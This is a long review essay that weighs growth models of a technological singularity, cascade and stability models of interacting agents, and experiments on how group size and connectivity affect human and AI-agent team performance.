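Kendiukhov (2020), in *A Finite-Time Technological Singularity Model With Artificial Intelligence Self-Improvement*, shows how much the outcome depends on the assumed growth rate. In his illustration, AI starts at a hundredth of human ability and doubles every 18 months while humans design it, so it catches up after about ten years. It then takes over its own design. Its ability, A, becomes infinite about 2.2 years later if the growth rate is proportional to A², but stays finite if the rate is proportional to A log A.

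The difference may not matter much in practice. If A starts at 2 and takes a year to double for the first time under Kurzweil's formula, it will have doubled a thousand times within ten years, which no real quantity could do.

Sandberg also points out that Kurzweil's earlier equations, which likewise produce double exponential growth, assume that the resources society spends on computing rise on a fixed exponential schedule. If growing knowledge also enlarged the economy that pays for the computers, the equations would have a singularity instead. The benefit of a larger community could also stop growing altogether. In a model by Rein Taagepera that Sandberg describes, population growth speeds up technology only until the population reaches a certain size. Beyond that, technology grows exponentially, unless natural resources run short first.

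### Inventions made from other inventions

Another argument for acceleration builds on the economist Brian Arthur's suggestion that people invent mainly by combining things that already exist. *On singularities in combination-driven models of technological innovation* (Solé, Amor and Valverde, 2014) expresses this idea in equations. Ten inventions make 45 possible pairs and a hundred make 4,950, so the number of pairs grows roughly as the square of the number of inventions. If a fixed share of the pairs yields something new each year, r is 2 and growth is singular.

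But old inventions go out of use. Solé and colleagues first assume that this happens slowly, with people's chance of reusing an invention proportional to (number of later inventions)^−γ. If each new invention combines m earlier ones, then r equals m × (1 − γ). When inventions combine in pairs (m = 2), growth is singular if γ is below 1/2 and exponential if γ is exactly 1/2. At γ = 1/2, people reuse an invention followed by a hundred later ones a tenth as often as an invention followed by only one.

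If inventions fade faster, with the chance of reuse falling by a fixed percentage for every later invention, no singularity is possible and growth eventually becomes linear. To see why, suppose people can use only the latest thousand inventions. There are then always about 500,000 usable pairs, which yield the same number of inventions every year.

Before the stock of inventions outgrows that limit, almost all of them are still usable and growth looks hyperbolic. A curve with a singularity would fit data from this early period quite well, but its prediction would be wrong. Inventions in this model also age with the number of newer inventions rather than with time, so faster invention makes each one obsolete sooner.

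Neither version limits how many combinations people can try. A million inventions make about 500 billion pairs, and somebody has to think of a pair and test it before it becomes an invention. If people can test only a limited number each year, untested pairs accumulate without speeding up invention.

The "theory of the adjacent possible", proposed by the biologist Stuart Kauffman and others, goes further and counts combinations of any size. In the simplest form given by Bellina, De Marzo and Loreto (2024), in *Modelling Singularities in Macroevolution*, M things combine in 2^M − 1 ways (a single thing counts as a combination), and a fixed share of these succeed at each step:

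next total = present total + share × (2^M − 1)

If we start with ten things and one combination in a hundred succeeds, the total goes from 10 to 20, then to about 10,500, and then to a number with more than 3,000 digits. It is hard to imagine anything real growing like this for long, but the total is still finite after every step.

Bellina and colleagues show that the singularity appears only if we replace the steps with a smooth flow, in which every new thing starts combining the instant it exists. In this example, the smooth version becomes infinite about a seventh of the way through the first step, before the stepwise version has added anything. Bellina and colleagues warn against reading too much into this singularity, because people, patents and tools come in whole numbers and take time to make.

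### When each loop takes time

Ord turns this warning into a general result. Even the feedback between a microphone and a loudspeaker gets louder in steps. If they are 30 metres apart, each step lasts about a tenth of a second, the time sound takes to travel between them. In AI development, the steps can last months or years.

In Ord's model, each trip round the feedback loop has a generation time and produces a gain in capability. He proves that growth is singular if and only if:

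1. the generation times have a finite sum; and
2. the gains add up to more than any finite amount.

If the generation times have no finite sum, only finitely many loops finish by any given date, so the total gain by then is finite. If the total gain has a finite limit, capability stays bounded however many loops finish. If the generation times have a finite sum and the total gain has no finite limit, infinitely many loops finish by some date and carry capability past every level.

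Exceeding one condition by a wide margin can't make up for failing the other. With a fixed generation time, singular growth is impossible no matter how large the gains are. For example, the smooth equation with r = 2 gives a singularity, but the same equation with fixed steps gives double exponential growth. Smooth models need an unusual formula, such as A log A, to produce super-exponential growth without a singularity. In Ord's model, such growth normally occurs when gains grow fast but the loop can't keep getting shorter.

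Ord gives two extreme examples. In the first, the nth loop takes 1/n years and multiplies capability (A) by 2^A. In the second, it takes 1/n^1.01 years, which is only slightly less, and adds just 1/n to capability. Only the second is singular, but the first, starting from a capability of 1, reaches a number with more than 600 digits in just over two years. The second takes about a century to reach its singularity, and after half that time it has gained only about 70. Knowing whether growth is singular therefore does little to help predict how fast it will be in any period that matters to us.

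The clearest case of a feedback loop with shrinking cycle times is Ord's version of an example from Solomonoff. Suppose AI systems do the research that makes computers faster, and the first doubling of computer speed takes two years. The AI systems run on those computers, so they then work twice as fast and finish the next doubling in one year, the one after that in half a year, then a quarter. These times add up to four years, so infinitely many doublings would be complete by then.

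Now suppose that no loop can take less than three months, perhaps because it takes that long to make a new chip.

| Doubling | Complete if loop times keep halving | Complete if no loop takes under three months |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Year 2 | Year 2 |
| 2 | Year 3 | Year 3 |
| 3 | Year 3.5 | Year 3.5 |
| 4 | Year 3.75 | Year 3.75 |
| 5 | Year 3.875 | Year 4 |
| 6 | Year 3.94 | Year 4.25 |
| 12 | Year 3.999 | Year 5.75 |

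The two cases are identical until year 3.75. After that, growth with the three-month minimum is only exponential, but it is still 16-fold a year, compared with about 1.4-fold at the start.

Solomonoff's original equations have no minimum loop time. He assumed that the cost of computing normally halves every four years, and that the rate of improvement is proportional to the size of the computer science community, human and artificial together. If each year's spending could buy AI equal to the whole human community at the starting price, the community would become infinite after 4.6 years. With a hundredth of that spending, it would take 21.5 years, so even a very large cut in investment delays the singularity by only about 17 years. Solomonoff didn't take the infinity literally, and for a case with a tenth of the first case's spending, he predicted growth of at least a hundredfold over 11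 years.

*Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (Moravec, 1999) models the growth of knowledge instead of money. Each unit of knowledge added multiplies computer speed by the same factor. If humans add knowledge at a steady pace, speed grows exponentially, as it has under Moore's law. If computers add knowledge at a rate proportional to their speed, speed in the model becomes infinite in a finite time. Sandberg describes a version in which humans and computers work together, and knowledge grows steadily for a long time, then rises sharply only near the end.

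Moravec later found that infinitely many generations of computers can fit into a finite time even without exponential improvement. The loop times have a finite sum if the nth generation is n² times as fast as the first, but not if it is only n times as fast.

Ord thinks it very unlikely that generation times can get arbitrarily close to zero. Developing a successor to today's most advanced chip-printing machines may take decades, and improving the main stage of a model's training takes months. An AI system can rewrite the software tools around it in seconds, but he expects those gains to run out quickly if the model itself doesn't change. He describes a plausible intelligence explosion in four phases:

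1. Progress is exponential at the pace of human research.
2. AI takes over more of the work, loops get shorter and growth is super-exponential.
3. Loops reach their minimum length and growth is exponential again, but much faster.
4. Capability approaches some limit and growth levels off.

Limited hardware, a lack of training data, or flaws in the system that started the process could stop growth before intelligence reaches the highest level that physics allows.

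The second step of the argument from interacting decision-makers, that density shortens decision loops, is therefore not enough for singular growth. The loops would have to keep getting shorter, with no minimum length. Software can make decisions much faster than people, but many improvements also depend on building something or waiting for an experiment. There could still be a singularity in the looser sense of change too fast for people to follow. Ord notes that AI research running at ten times its human pace would deliver a decade of progress every year, even if growth never accelerated again.

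It would be hard to tell from data which kind of growth was under way. Suppose some measure of AI capability grew by 10 per cent one month, 20 per cent the next and 30 per cent the month after. A rising percentage rate always leads to a singularity in the equation with A^r, but not in general, and this pattern would never produce one however long it continued. Ord's two conditions depend on all the loops still to come, so no finite record can show whether they hold. He suggests that AI companies should report their generation times, since these would at least show how far the loop has shortened and whether it is still shortening.

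Whether growth appears to accelerate also depends on how it is measured. Chess programs' Elo ratings, which measure playing strength, have risen roughly in a straight line. But the Elo scale is logarithmic, so the same programs' odds of beating a fixed opponent have risen exponentially. Neither scale is obviously the right one. Switching between a measure and its logarithm can make super-exponential growth appear or disappear, although it can't remove a singularity.

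Some changes of measure can make a finite improvement appear infinite. For example, if a machine becomes perfectly reliable, the average time it runs before making a mistake becomes infinite, while its success rate reaches only 100 per cent.

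## When many agents react to one another: cascades, stability and chaos

The growth equations have terms for people, machines and inventions but not for interaction density. Most models that include it come from statistics, ecology and physics. They are mainly relevant to step 1 of the argument, the claim that denser interaction makes each decision trigger more decisions.

### How large a cascade gets

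In 1971 the statistician Alan Hawkes described a process in which events make further events more likely. Seismologists now use it for aftershocks and economists for trades. Some events arrive from outside at a steady background rate. Every event, whatever caused it, then raises the rate for a while:

rate of events now = background rate + what remains of the boost from each past event

Laub, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Hawkes Models And Their Applications*, describe this as a family tree. An outside event is an immigrant, and the events it triggers are its children, who can have children of their own. The branching ratio, n, is the average number of children. One outside event therefore has n children on average, n² grandchildren and so on. Counting the outside event itself, the total is

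1 + n + n² + n³ + … = 1/(1 − n)

as long as n is below 1. That comes to 2 events at n = 0.5, 10 at 0.9 and 100 at 0.99.

*Hawkes Processes* (2015) shows that the average cascade size is infinite once n reaches 1. Even at n = 1.1, about 82 per cent of cascades end because their first few events happen to trigger too few others, while the rest keep growing.

The formula 1/(1 − n) does not depend on how quickly agents react. Laub and colleagues suggest modeling the number of events each event directly triggers separately from the delay before they occur. If 100 events a day arrive from outside and n is 0.9, the long-run average is 1,000 events a day, whether reactions take an hour or a millisecond. Shorter delays only make each cascade finish sooner and activity come in sharper bursts.

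Delays do affect the number of events if n is above 1. With n at 1.1, cutting the average delay from an hour to a minute makes the rate of events double about every seven minutes instead of every seven hours, though growth is still only exponential.

### Whether density raises the branching ratio

Suppose each agent's decision reaches k others, and each of them responds with probability p. Each decision then triggers an average of n = k × p responses. Doubling k doubles n only if p stays the same. If agents divide a fixed amount of attention among all the messages they receive, doubling k halves p and leaves n unchanged.

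Twitter data come close to this second case. In *How Visibility and Divided Attention Constrain Social Contagion*, Hodas and Lerman (2012) tracked about 2,000 web links that 487,000 users passed on in the autumn of 2010. They measured how likely a user was to repost a link after receiving it exactly once. In their fitted curve, this probability falls by about 40 per cent each time the number of accounts a user follows doubles, compared with 50 per cent under a pure 1/k rule. They attribute the difference to heavier users following more accounts, so the effect of extra connections alone may be even closer to 1/k.

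The table starts with invented values, k = 10 and p = 3 per cent, and assumes that everyone follows as many accounts as follow them.

| Others reached (k) | p stays at 3% | p falls as on Twitter | p falls as 1/k |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | n = 0.3, 1.4 events in all | n = 0.3, 1.4 events | n = 0.3, 1.4 events |
| 20 | n = 0.6, 2.5 events | n = 0.36, 1.6 events | n = 0.3, 1.4 events |
| 40 | n = 1.2, can run away | n = 0.42, 1.7 events | n = 0.3, 1.4 events |

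Hodas and Lerman also found that people who follow more accounts respond sooner, when they respond at all, with a median delay inversely proportional to the number of accounts they follow. New posts probably push old ones out of sight, which prevents late responses and so lowers the average delay without anyone deciding faster. The finding therefore probably doesn't support step 2, that density shortens decision loops.

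*Competition-induced criticality in a model of meme popularity* (Gleeson, Ward and colleagues, 2013) gives a simpler example of the same thing. In its model, each user has a screen with room for one meme. Posting a meme puts it on every follower's screen, replacing whatever was there. Most posts repeat the meme on the user's own screen, but some introduce a new one. If one post in twenty is new, memes average twenty posts each, however many followers people have. More followers help a meme spread, but rival memes also replace it sooner, and the two effects cancel. With 100 followers each instead of ten, the average meme approaches its total of twenty posts about nine times sooner.

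Around that average, most memes in this model barely spread and a few become enormous, as on real social networks. Someone who looked only at the famous ones would wrongly conclude that the network had become explosive.

Density can also stop a cascade outright. In Duncan Watts's 2002 model, an agent acts only after a certain share of its neighbours have acted. If the threshold is 20 per cent, one active neighbour is enough to move an agent with four neighbours, but not one with ten. According to *Epidemic processes in complex networks* (2014), if everyone in a random network has the same threshold, one event can set off a network-wide cascade only if the average number of neighbours is between 1 and 1/threshold, which is 5 in this example. Below that range the network is too fragmented, and above it each agent has too many inactive neighbours.

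Real agents differ in how readily they react to others. Meador-Woodruff and Ghoshal (2026), in *Interplay Between Network Heterogeneity and Activation Thresholds in Global Cascades*, let thresholds vary between agents and found that extra connections help a cascade if enough agents have very low thresholds, and hinder it otherwise.

### Populations of AI agents

The best evidence so far on p among AI agents comes from Moltbook, a discussion site resembling Reddit that opened in January 2026 and is meant only for AI agents. Its agents reacted faster than people on Reddit but produced shorter chains, although one might expect p to hold up better among agents because software doesn't get tired. Eziz (2026), in *Fast Response or Silence*, analysed the site's first week, with about 223,000 comments. Only 9.6 per cent of comments got a reply, and the median wait for those that did was 4.6 seconds.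 On six Reddit forums about programming, data science and AI, 36 per cent of comments got a reply, usually after a much longer wait.

A post that drew any comments got 5.57 direct replies on average. Those replies got 0.153 replies each, and the next layer got 0.008, for a total of 6.4 comments per thread, or 7.4 events including the post. A uniform branching ratio of 0.87, meaning that every post and comment gets 0.87 direct replies on average, would produce the same total. So a high average branching ratio can come from many agents responding to the same outside event while barely responding to one another. This is a reason to be cautious about the branching ratios estimated for financial markets.

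*Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (De Marzo, Marin and Garcia, 2026) tracked about 185,000 active agents on Moltbook over eight months. The number active each week peaked near 124,000 around the launch, then fell by more than a factor of ten. Larger discussions were wider but hardly deeper. A discussion 100 times as large as another would be about 1.6 times as deep, compared with about ten times as deep if each comment triggered one more on average. A ten-hour-old post drew new comments at roughly a tenth of the rate of a one-hour-old post, much as interest fades among people.

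It isn't clear why the agents replied so little. Eziz mentions the site's ranking of posts, its moderation and the agents' schedules, any of which could produce this pattern. Reply times also vary a lot between communities. In *MoltGraph* (2026), another dataset from the site, the median is seven minutes in one community and 20 hours in another.

In contrast, agents built on language models answered too readily in the simulated email networks of *Can LLM Agents Simulate Dynamic Networks?* (2026). Prompting them all at regular intervals inflated the traffic, so the paper used a Hawkes process to decide when each agent could act. For AI agents, p may therefore depend less on any natural limit than on how often their owners run them and what they are told to answer. Owners who pay for every response have some reason to keep p low, but a trading firm that profits from reacting to everything does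 not.

AI agents may also respond in unison, because many run on the same model and read the same signals. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) gives the example of a small price cut that makes many shopping agents switch sellers at once. The seller responds, and the agents all react to that too.

The branching ratio doesn't measure this danger. Suppose a price cut reaches 1,000 shopping agents, each with a 0.05 per cent chance of switching, so n is 0.5. If they decide independently, more than three will almost never switch together. If they all decide alike, all 1,000 switch after one price cut in 2,000, and none switch after the rest. The average number of switches per price cut is the same in both cases, and observers would learn little about the risk from a long quiet record.

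### When reactions can cancel

So far every response has added to the total. In many systems, though, some influences push up and others push down. One firm's expansion, for example, helps its suppliers and hurts its rivals. In 1972 the theoretical ecologist Robert May worked out the conditions under which a large system of this kind returns to rest after a small disturbance.

He started with S parts, each of which would settle down if left alone. (In ecology, the parts are species.) He then linked them at random. Any part affects any other with probability C, the connectance. The effects are as often negative as positive, and s is their typical strength, relative to the strength with which each part corrects itself. If S is large, the system is almost certainly stable when

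s × √(S × C) < 1

and almost certainly unstable when the left side is above 1. More parts, more links or stronger links can all push it over the edge. As *Will a Large Complex System be Stable?* (2026) puts it, a growing system needs ever stronger self-regulation.

S × C is roughly the number of others that affect each part, so it closely matches interaction density. If ten others affect each part, the system is stable when s is below 0.32. If 40 do, s must be below 0.16. Quadrupling the number of links only halves the limit on their strength, because random pushes in opposite directions partly cancel.

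If all the influences are positive, they don't cancel one another out. *Stability criteria for complex ecosystems* (Allesina and Tang, 2012) shows that a system whose parts help one another is stable only if the number of links per part multiplied by their average strength is below 1. This is the same condition as k × p < 1 for a cascade.

The difference matters when attention is limited. If the strength of each link, s, falls as 1/k, raising k leaves the stability of a network of purely positive influences unchanged but makes a network of mixed influences more stable, because s × √k falls. A denser society whose members spread a fixed amount of attention across more links could therefore be more stable than a sparse one.

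Ecologists have objected for decades to May's assumption that links are random. Allesina and Tang calculate how much the arrangement of links matters. With C at 0.1 and s at 0.5, a random system becomes unstable once it has 41 species. If all the links are between predators and prey, the threshold rises to 303, because a predator that eats more prey soon has less to eat, and this negative feedback steadies the system. If half the linked pairs help each other and half harm each other, the threshold falls to 15.

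Realistic structure doesn't always make a system more stable, though. In Allesina and Tang's simulations, arranging the predators and prey as in a plausible food web reduced the largest network that was usually stable from 314 species to 149. *Conditional Random Matrix Ensembles and the Stability of Dynamical Systems* (Kirk, 2015) argues more broadly that no single property, such as size, determines whether a system is stable, and that ignoring a system's structure can make it look less stable than it is. *Complexity-stability relationships in competitive disordered dynamical systems* (2024) notes that rainforests, with their many strongly linked species, tend to be more stable than sparse arctic communities. It also argues that even some random systems become more stable as they grow.

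May himself pointed out that dividing a system into separate groups can make it more stable. In the simulations he cited, twelve species with 15 per cent of the possible links were almost never stable. When they were split into three separate groups of four, with the same number of links overall, they were stable 35 per cent of the time. This gives some support to the patchwork of communities that Veitas and Weinbaum recommend, at least if the aim is to contain shocks.

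Even where May's condition fails, we can conclude only that a small disturbance grows at first. The system might then crash, settle somewhere else or fluctuate indefinitely. To work out which, we need to model the agents' behaviour beyond this initial growth.

### Agents who learn from each other's moves

Children quickly learn to draw every game of noughts and crosses. Galla and Farmer (2011), in *Complex dynamics in learning complicated games*, asked whether players' strategies also settle down in games with many more options. They simulated two players, each with 50 possible moves and payoffs drawn at random. Each player keeps a score for every move. Each round, the player forgets a fixed percentage of each score and adds what that move would have earned against the opponent's current mix of moves. Players are more likely to choose moves with higher scores.

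In some games, both players settled on a fixed strategy. In others, their strategies cycled or varied chaotically, so that a player might hardly ever choose a move for a long time and then suddenly favour it. Players tended to settle if they forgot quickly and one player's gain was the other's loss, and to behave chaotically if they had long memories and their payoffs were unrelated.

Sanders, Galla and Farmer (2016), in *The prevalence of chaotic dynamics in games with many players*, then added players. When payoffs are unrelated, learning settles only if

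rate of forgetting / sensitivity to scores > √(e × number of opponents)

where e is about 2.72. The threshold is 1.6 for one opponent, 3.3 for four and 6.6 for sixteen. Four times as many opponents means that players must forget twice as fast, which is the same square-root pattern as in May's condition. Competition doesn't prevent this. Two players in a strictly zero-sum game will settle if they forget at all, but with three or more even a zero-sum game can be chaotic.

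Here density does matter, because every player's payoff depends on every other player's move. But the result has limits. Sanders and colleagues could simulate at most five players, with only four moves each at that size, and the formula for larger groups assumes an unlimited number of moves. Galla and Farmer say the rates of forgetting and sensitivity measured in experiments with people are near or inside the chaotic range, but those experiments mostly used small games. *Towards a taxonomy of learning dynamics in 2 x 2 games* (2017) finds chaos even with two moves each, but leaves open whether cleverer players would do the same.

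If the models are right, a large group of competing learners may never reach a stable arrangement, because each player's improvement makes what the others have learned less useful. That gives some support to a singularity in the sense of a prediction horizon. But the changes in strategy don't accelerate, and the payoffs rise and fall in bursts with no upward trend.

Sanders and colleagues found that players with largely shared interests do settle, but if their memories are long, they might end up in many different places, depending on where they started. A research community probably resembles this case more than a stock market does, so its danger would be getting stuck on a mediocre approach.

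### When cascades improve results

*Self-Organization to the Edge of Ergodicity Breaking in a Complex Adaptive System* (Lesmana, Feng and colleagues, 2026) connects cascades to performance in a simulation of 256 agents who repeatedly choose between two actions. Each agent learns from experience, and its reward depends on what all the others choose. After every round, a newcomer with no experience and a randomly assigned tendency to experiment replaces the worst-performing agent.

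Each replacement disturbs the other agents, some of whom change their choices and disturb others in turn. Over a wide range of memory lengths, the population drifted towards a state where these cascades have a branching ratio of about 1. In that state, the agents earned more on average than the same kind of agents did without replacement, at any fixed level of experimentation. Smaller cascades leave the group trapped in a poor arrangement, while larger ones disrupt it too often for a good arrangement to last. Lesmana and colleagues also show that the branching ratio in their model is approximately the quantity that determines stability in May's sense, so cascades start to run away at about the same point where the system becomes unstable.

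This is the best support in these models for step 3, that activity adds up to capability. But the advantage depends heavily on the replacement rule, which removes whatever is performing worst, much as Wikipedia's editors remove bad passages. When Lesmana and colleagues kept the evolved agents but switched off replacement, the advantage disappeared. Any two agents in this model also always affect each other in the same way, which makes cooperation easier than it often is in practice. Every agent affects every other from the start, so the model can't show what happens as density rises, and rewards level off and stay there.

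### Support for the four steps

Step 1 holds in the cascade models if p falls more slowly than k rises and agents don't wait for a large share of their neighbours to act first. On Twitter, p fell almost as fast as k rose. Among AI agents, p could fall more slowly, but there is no sign of that yet on Moltbook. The models of stability and learning support the related claim that density can keep a system from settling, although structure and divided attention can reverse this effect.

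Step 2 has no real support. Delays are an input to a Hawkes process, and in the attention models, density makes responses come earlier without making anyone decide faster. Only the model by Lesmana and colleagues supports step 3.

As for step 4, a runaway cascade tends to run out of agents that can still respond. If each agent can respond only once and n starts at 2, n falls to 1 once half of them have responded, and the cascade then shrinks. It could keep accelerating only if the supply of agents grew or the delays kept getting shorter, and these models provide neither.

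## Experiments on group size and connection

In the cascade models, interaction led to better results only when a rule kept removing the worst performer. Experiments can test more directly whether interaction improves results. Researchers put people or AI agents into groups of different sizes, or connect them in different ways, and score what they produce.

### More people to learn from

Several of these experiments test a proposal by the anthropologist Joseph Henrich that larger groups are better at keeping and improving their skills. In 2013 Maxime Derex and colleagues had 366 male students design virtual arrowheads and fishing nets in groups of 2, 4, 8 or 16. Science News Explores' *Bigger groups make better tools* reports that each student watched a video on how to make a tool and then tried to draw one in a computer game, which he played 15 times. Between rounds, students could see their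 group members' scores and study one other member's design. Science News' *Bigger numbers, not better brains, smarten human cultures* reports that larger groups improved their designs more often.

More improvements per group don't necessarily mean that the members helped each other. A group of 16 makes eight times as many attempts as a group of two, so it should find more improvements even if everyone works alone. In *Group size and cultural complexity*, Andersson and Read (2014) reanalysed the data and concluded that the larger groups had done worse.

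Michael Muthukrishna and colleagues (2014) arranged people in chains to do image editing and knot-tying tasks, with each generation learning from the one before. In some chains a newcomer could learn from only one predecessor, and in others from five. The chains with five did markedly better, according to the review *The emergence of collective knowledge and cumulative culture*. Kempe and Mesoudi (2014), in *An experimental demonstration of the effect of group size on cultural accumulation*, also found that larger groups did better, using 80 people and jigsaw puzzles.

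Christine Caldwell and Ailsa Millen got a different result in 2010. Their participants built paper planes after looking at planes made by one, two or three predecessors, and the number of predecessors made no difference to how far the new planes flew. But everyone had the same total time to look, so people with three planes to study had less time for each.

In *Increasing population size can inhibit cumulative cultural evolution*, Fay, De Kleine and colleagues (2019) repeated the experiment with 543 students and kept the time per plane constant. In chains of eight generations, each student saw all the planes made by one, two or four predecessors and then built one. With one predecessor, planes flew 1.21 metres further in the eighth generation than in the first. With two, the gain was 0.22 metres, which could easily be chance, and with four, the planes flew slightly less far. Students who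 worked alone and built eight planes in a row improved by 1.38 metres, though they also had more practice.

The larger groups had better material to learn from, because their planes varied more and the best plane of the first generation flew further. But students who saw more planes copied them less accurately. Fay and colleagues suspect that four planes were too many to hold in memory at once.

This may also explain why the earlier experiments disagreed. Derex's and Muthukrishna's participants saw everyone's scores and could choose to study only the best work, whereas the plane builders had to look at everything. A larger group seems to help when its members can easily find the best example, and otherwise to use up their attention, as extra accounts do on Twitter.

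If skill in a group follows a bell curve, each doubling of the group improves the best available example by less than the previous doubling did, even with perfect information about who is best. The better of two people is on average 0.56 standard deviations above the mean, the best of four 1.03, the best of eight 1.42 and the best of sixteen 1.77.

### When everyone copies the same leader

In *Partial connectivity increases cultural accumulation within groups*, Derex and Boyd (2016) varied the connections between group members while keeping group size the same. They tested 144 students in 24 groups of six. The students mixed three ingredients at a time to make a remedy for a virtual virus. Two of the 56 possible starting mixtures each produced a new ingredient that opened a separate line of discovery, A or B. Both lines led to better remedies, but after the third discovery on either line,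 players could advance only by combining the third A ingredient with the third B ingredient.

In half the groups, everyone saw all five other players' remedies after each of the 72 trials. The other groups were split into three pairs, and for the first 36 trials players saw only their partner's remedies. After that, one player at a time visited another pair for three trials and then returned to their own pair.

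| Discovery | Fully connected groups (of 12) | Partly connected groups (of 12) |
|---|---|---|
| Third ingredient on line A | 6 | 11 |
| Third ingredient on line B | 4 | 8 |
| Both | 0 | 7 |

All seven groups that found both ingredients went on to combine them. The fully connected groups had led at first, because a good remedy reached everybody immediately. Players usually adopted a new ingredient within two trials of its discovery. But the whole group then followed the same line, and anyone who wanted to explore the other had to go back to much poorer remedies. These groups stopped improving after 35 trials on average, halfway through the game.

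The pairs had an advantage because they could start on different lines by chance. If each pair picks a line at random, all three pick the same one a quarter of the time. This happened in three of the 12 partly connected groups, which therefore had nothing to combine. In two other groups, the pairs started on different lines, but after a visit the less successful pairs switched to the better line, which eliminated the variety that isolation had produced.

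The result depends on the design of Derex and Boyd's game, in which players had to combine two lines to progress and could easily learn each other's recipes. Outside the laboratory, small isolated groups also lose skills when the people who have them die or leave. Derex and Boyd therefore expect an intermediate level of connection to work best, and Derex, Perreault and Boyd (2018), in *Divide and conquer*, reach the same conclusion.

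The winning groups were isolated first and connected later, and their breakthroughs came after contact increased. This partly supports the argument from interacting decision-makers, since more contact produced a burst of innovation. But the contact worked because isolation had given the pairs different things to share. If contact uses up variety faster than people create it, a rise in density would produce one burst of progress and then a slowdown.

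### Why fast-spreading networks sometimes win

Winter Mason and Duncan Watts reached nearly the opposite conclusion in 2012. In 256 online games, groups of 16 people searched a hidden map for the most rewarding spot and shared what they found through one of eight networks. Some networks were more efficient, meaning that information crossed them faster. A network can be efficient without giving anyone more contacts, so this comparison differs slightly from Derex and Boyd's. The efficient networks did "unambiguously better", a phrase *Copy or collaborate?* quotes from the paper.

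This surprised researchers because, in a well-known simulation by David Lazer and Allan Friedman, fully connected agents had done worse in the long run than agents who could see only their neighbours on a grid.

Derex and Boyd attribute the conflict to the different kinds of problem the players faced. On Mason and Watts's map, players could move to any spot on any turn, so a group stuck on a low hill could still find a higher one with a single lucky jump. In the remedy game, players had to make each discovery before they could attempt the next, and historians of technology describe real inventions in much the same way.

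Which network performs better also depends on how people copy. Barkoczi and Galesic simulated ten networks in *Social learning strategies modify the effect of network structure on group performance* and could reproduce either result by changing the copying rule. Efficient networks performed better when agents copied the most common solution among their contacts, and inefficient ones did better when agents copied whoever was doing best. Copying the best performer can lead everyone to adopt the same good solution, and a slower network gives the others time to discover something else first. *Copy or collaborate?* adds that the better network can also depend on whether agents copy finished solutions or work on them together.

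*Impact of network structure on collective learning* reports the experiment closest to ordinary professional work, which took place in a data science competition. Groups with inefficient networks did better in every trial. Analysts who all adopt the current best model presumably stop exploring alternatives, as the fully connected remedy-makers did.

Dense or efficient connections spread good solutions but reduce variety, and which effect matters more depends on the task. Spreading matters more when people can improve a solution in small steps or reach a better one from anywhere, and variety does when progress comes from combining things that people developed separately. Groups may also need different connections at different times, since the fully connected groups making remedies were ahead for the first half of the game.

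A simulation in *Cultural selection shapes network structure* shows that the trade-off can be sudden. As the average number of contacts rises past about five, the population abruptly becomes much more skilled but keeps fewer kinds of skill. The population has moved from one state to another, but someone who saw only the jump might think that density had set off accelerating progress.

This is a problem for models in which people invent by combining existing things, because denser contact could slow invention instead of accelerating it if everybody ends up working with the same few things. But the laboratory groups had only six to sixteen members, and a world with many thousands of specialities could become much better connected before it lost its variety.

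### Teams of AI agents

Researchers can control experiments much more tightly with AI agents than with students, because they can run the same model alone or in a team, with the same tools and instructions. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) did this for 260 combinations of model, task and team design in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*. They used nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and gave each team roughly the same total reasoning budget as a single agent. Most teams had three working agents. In the four team designs, agents worked independently, debated each other, reported to a coordinator, or reported to a coordinator and also had some direct discussion.

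The table shows the percentage of tasks solved, averaged over the models.

| Task | One agent | Best team design | Worst team design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35 | 63 | 55 |
| Web research | 32 | 35 | 21 |
| Office work | 63 | 66 | 56 |
| Command-line tasks | 34 | 35 | 28 |
| Fixing software | 52 | 51 | 44 |
| Crafting objects in Minecraft | 57 | 35 | 17 |

Financial analysis is easy to split among agents. One can read the regulatory news while another goes through company filings and a third looks at operations, and a coordinator then combines their findings. Crafting in Minecraft doesn't split up this way, and a single agent can make a stone wall by looking up the recipe, placing the stone and crafting the wall. The team assigned the recipe to one agent and the inventory to another, although neither job needed doing separately, and then used much of its budget on messages.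 Across all tasks and team designs, the average effect of using a team was almost zero.

Kim, Gu and colleagues conclude that extra agents stop helping once a single agent can solve about 45 per cent of the tasks. In their check on the software and command-line tasks, this rule fitted 15 of 16 combinations of model and task. But the best teams still gained a little on the office tasks, where single agents were well above the threshold, and gained almost nothing on the command-line tasks, where single agents were well below it. The effect also stops being statistically significant when the analysis allows for the 260 results coming from only six sets of tasks. How well the work divides seems to be a better guide to whether extra agents will help.

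Kim, Gu and colleagues also estimate that errors grew 17-fold in teams of independent agents but only about fourfold in teams with a coordinator. They based these estimates on the extra work in the agents' transcripts, not on a count of wrong answers. Failure rates differed much less. Independent teams failed 63 per cent of their tasks, compared with 53 per cent for a single agent and 54 per cent for teams with a coordinator.

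The independent agents' errors weren't a cascade either, because the agents never reacted to one another. The software joined their answers together without comparing them, so the bad ones stayed in. Like the students with four paper planes, these teams had plenty of variety but no good way of selecting from it. Teams whose agents debated solved 48 per cent of their tasks, against 37 per cent for the independent teams. But a single agent solved 47 per cent, so debate did little more than make up for the loss from using separate agents.

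Larger teams needed more reasoning turns and did not always perform better. With Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, performance peaked at seven agents and then fell. With the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro, debating teams peaked at a smaller size. Kim, Gu and colleagues estimate that going from three agents to six nearly triples the number of reasoning turns, though the estimate is rough because it mixes teams of different designs. They tested no team of more than nine agents, so their results are a very small sample for the societies of trillions that Evans and colleagues imagine.

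A more recent study of teams of agents that build web applications, *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026), found a similar limit. The amount of text each agent processed was lowest in teams of about eight. In larger teams it rose, so doubling the team more than doubled the total cost of the job. A higher cost doesn't imply lower quality, and a company might still pay for twenty agents if they finished sooner.

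These findings bear on λ, the exponent in Jones's growth equation that measures how much extra researchers help. Fay and colleagues note that people in larger brainstorming groups each produce fewer ideas on average, which suggests a λ below 1. The rising overhead in large AI teams suggests the same. In financial analysis, by contrast, a team got much more out of the same budget than one agent did, but this shows the value of dividing the work well, not of adding more workers. Solomonoff's idea that the greatest gains would come inside one machine seems fairly plausible here, because a single agent keeps all its reasoning in one memory, while a team has to compress it into messages.

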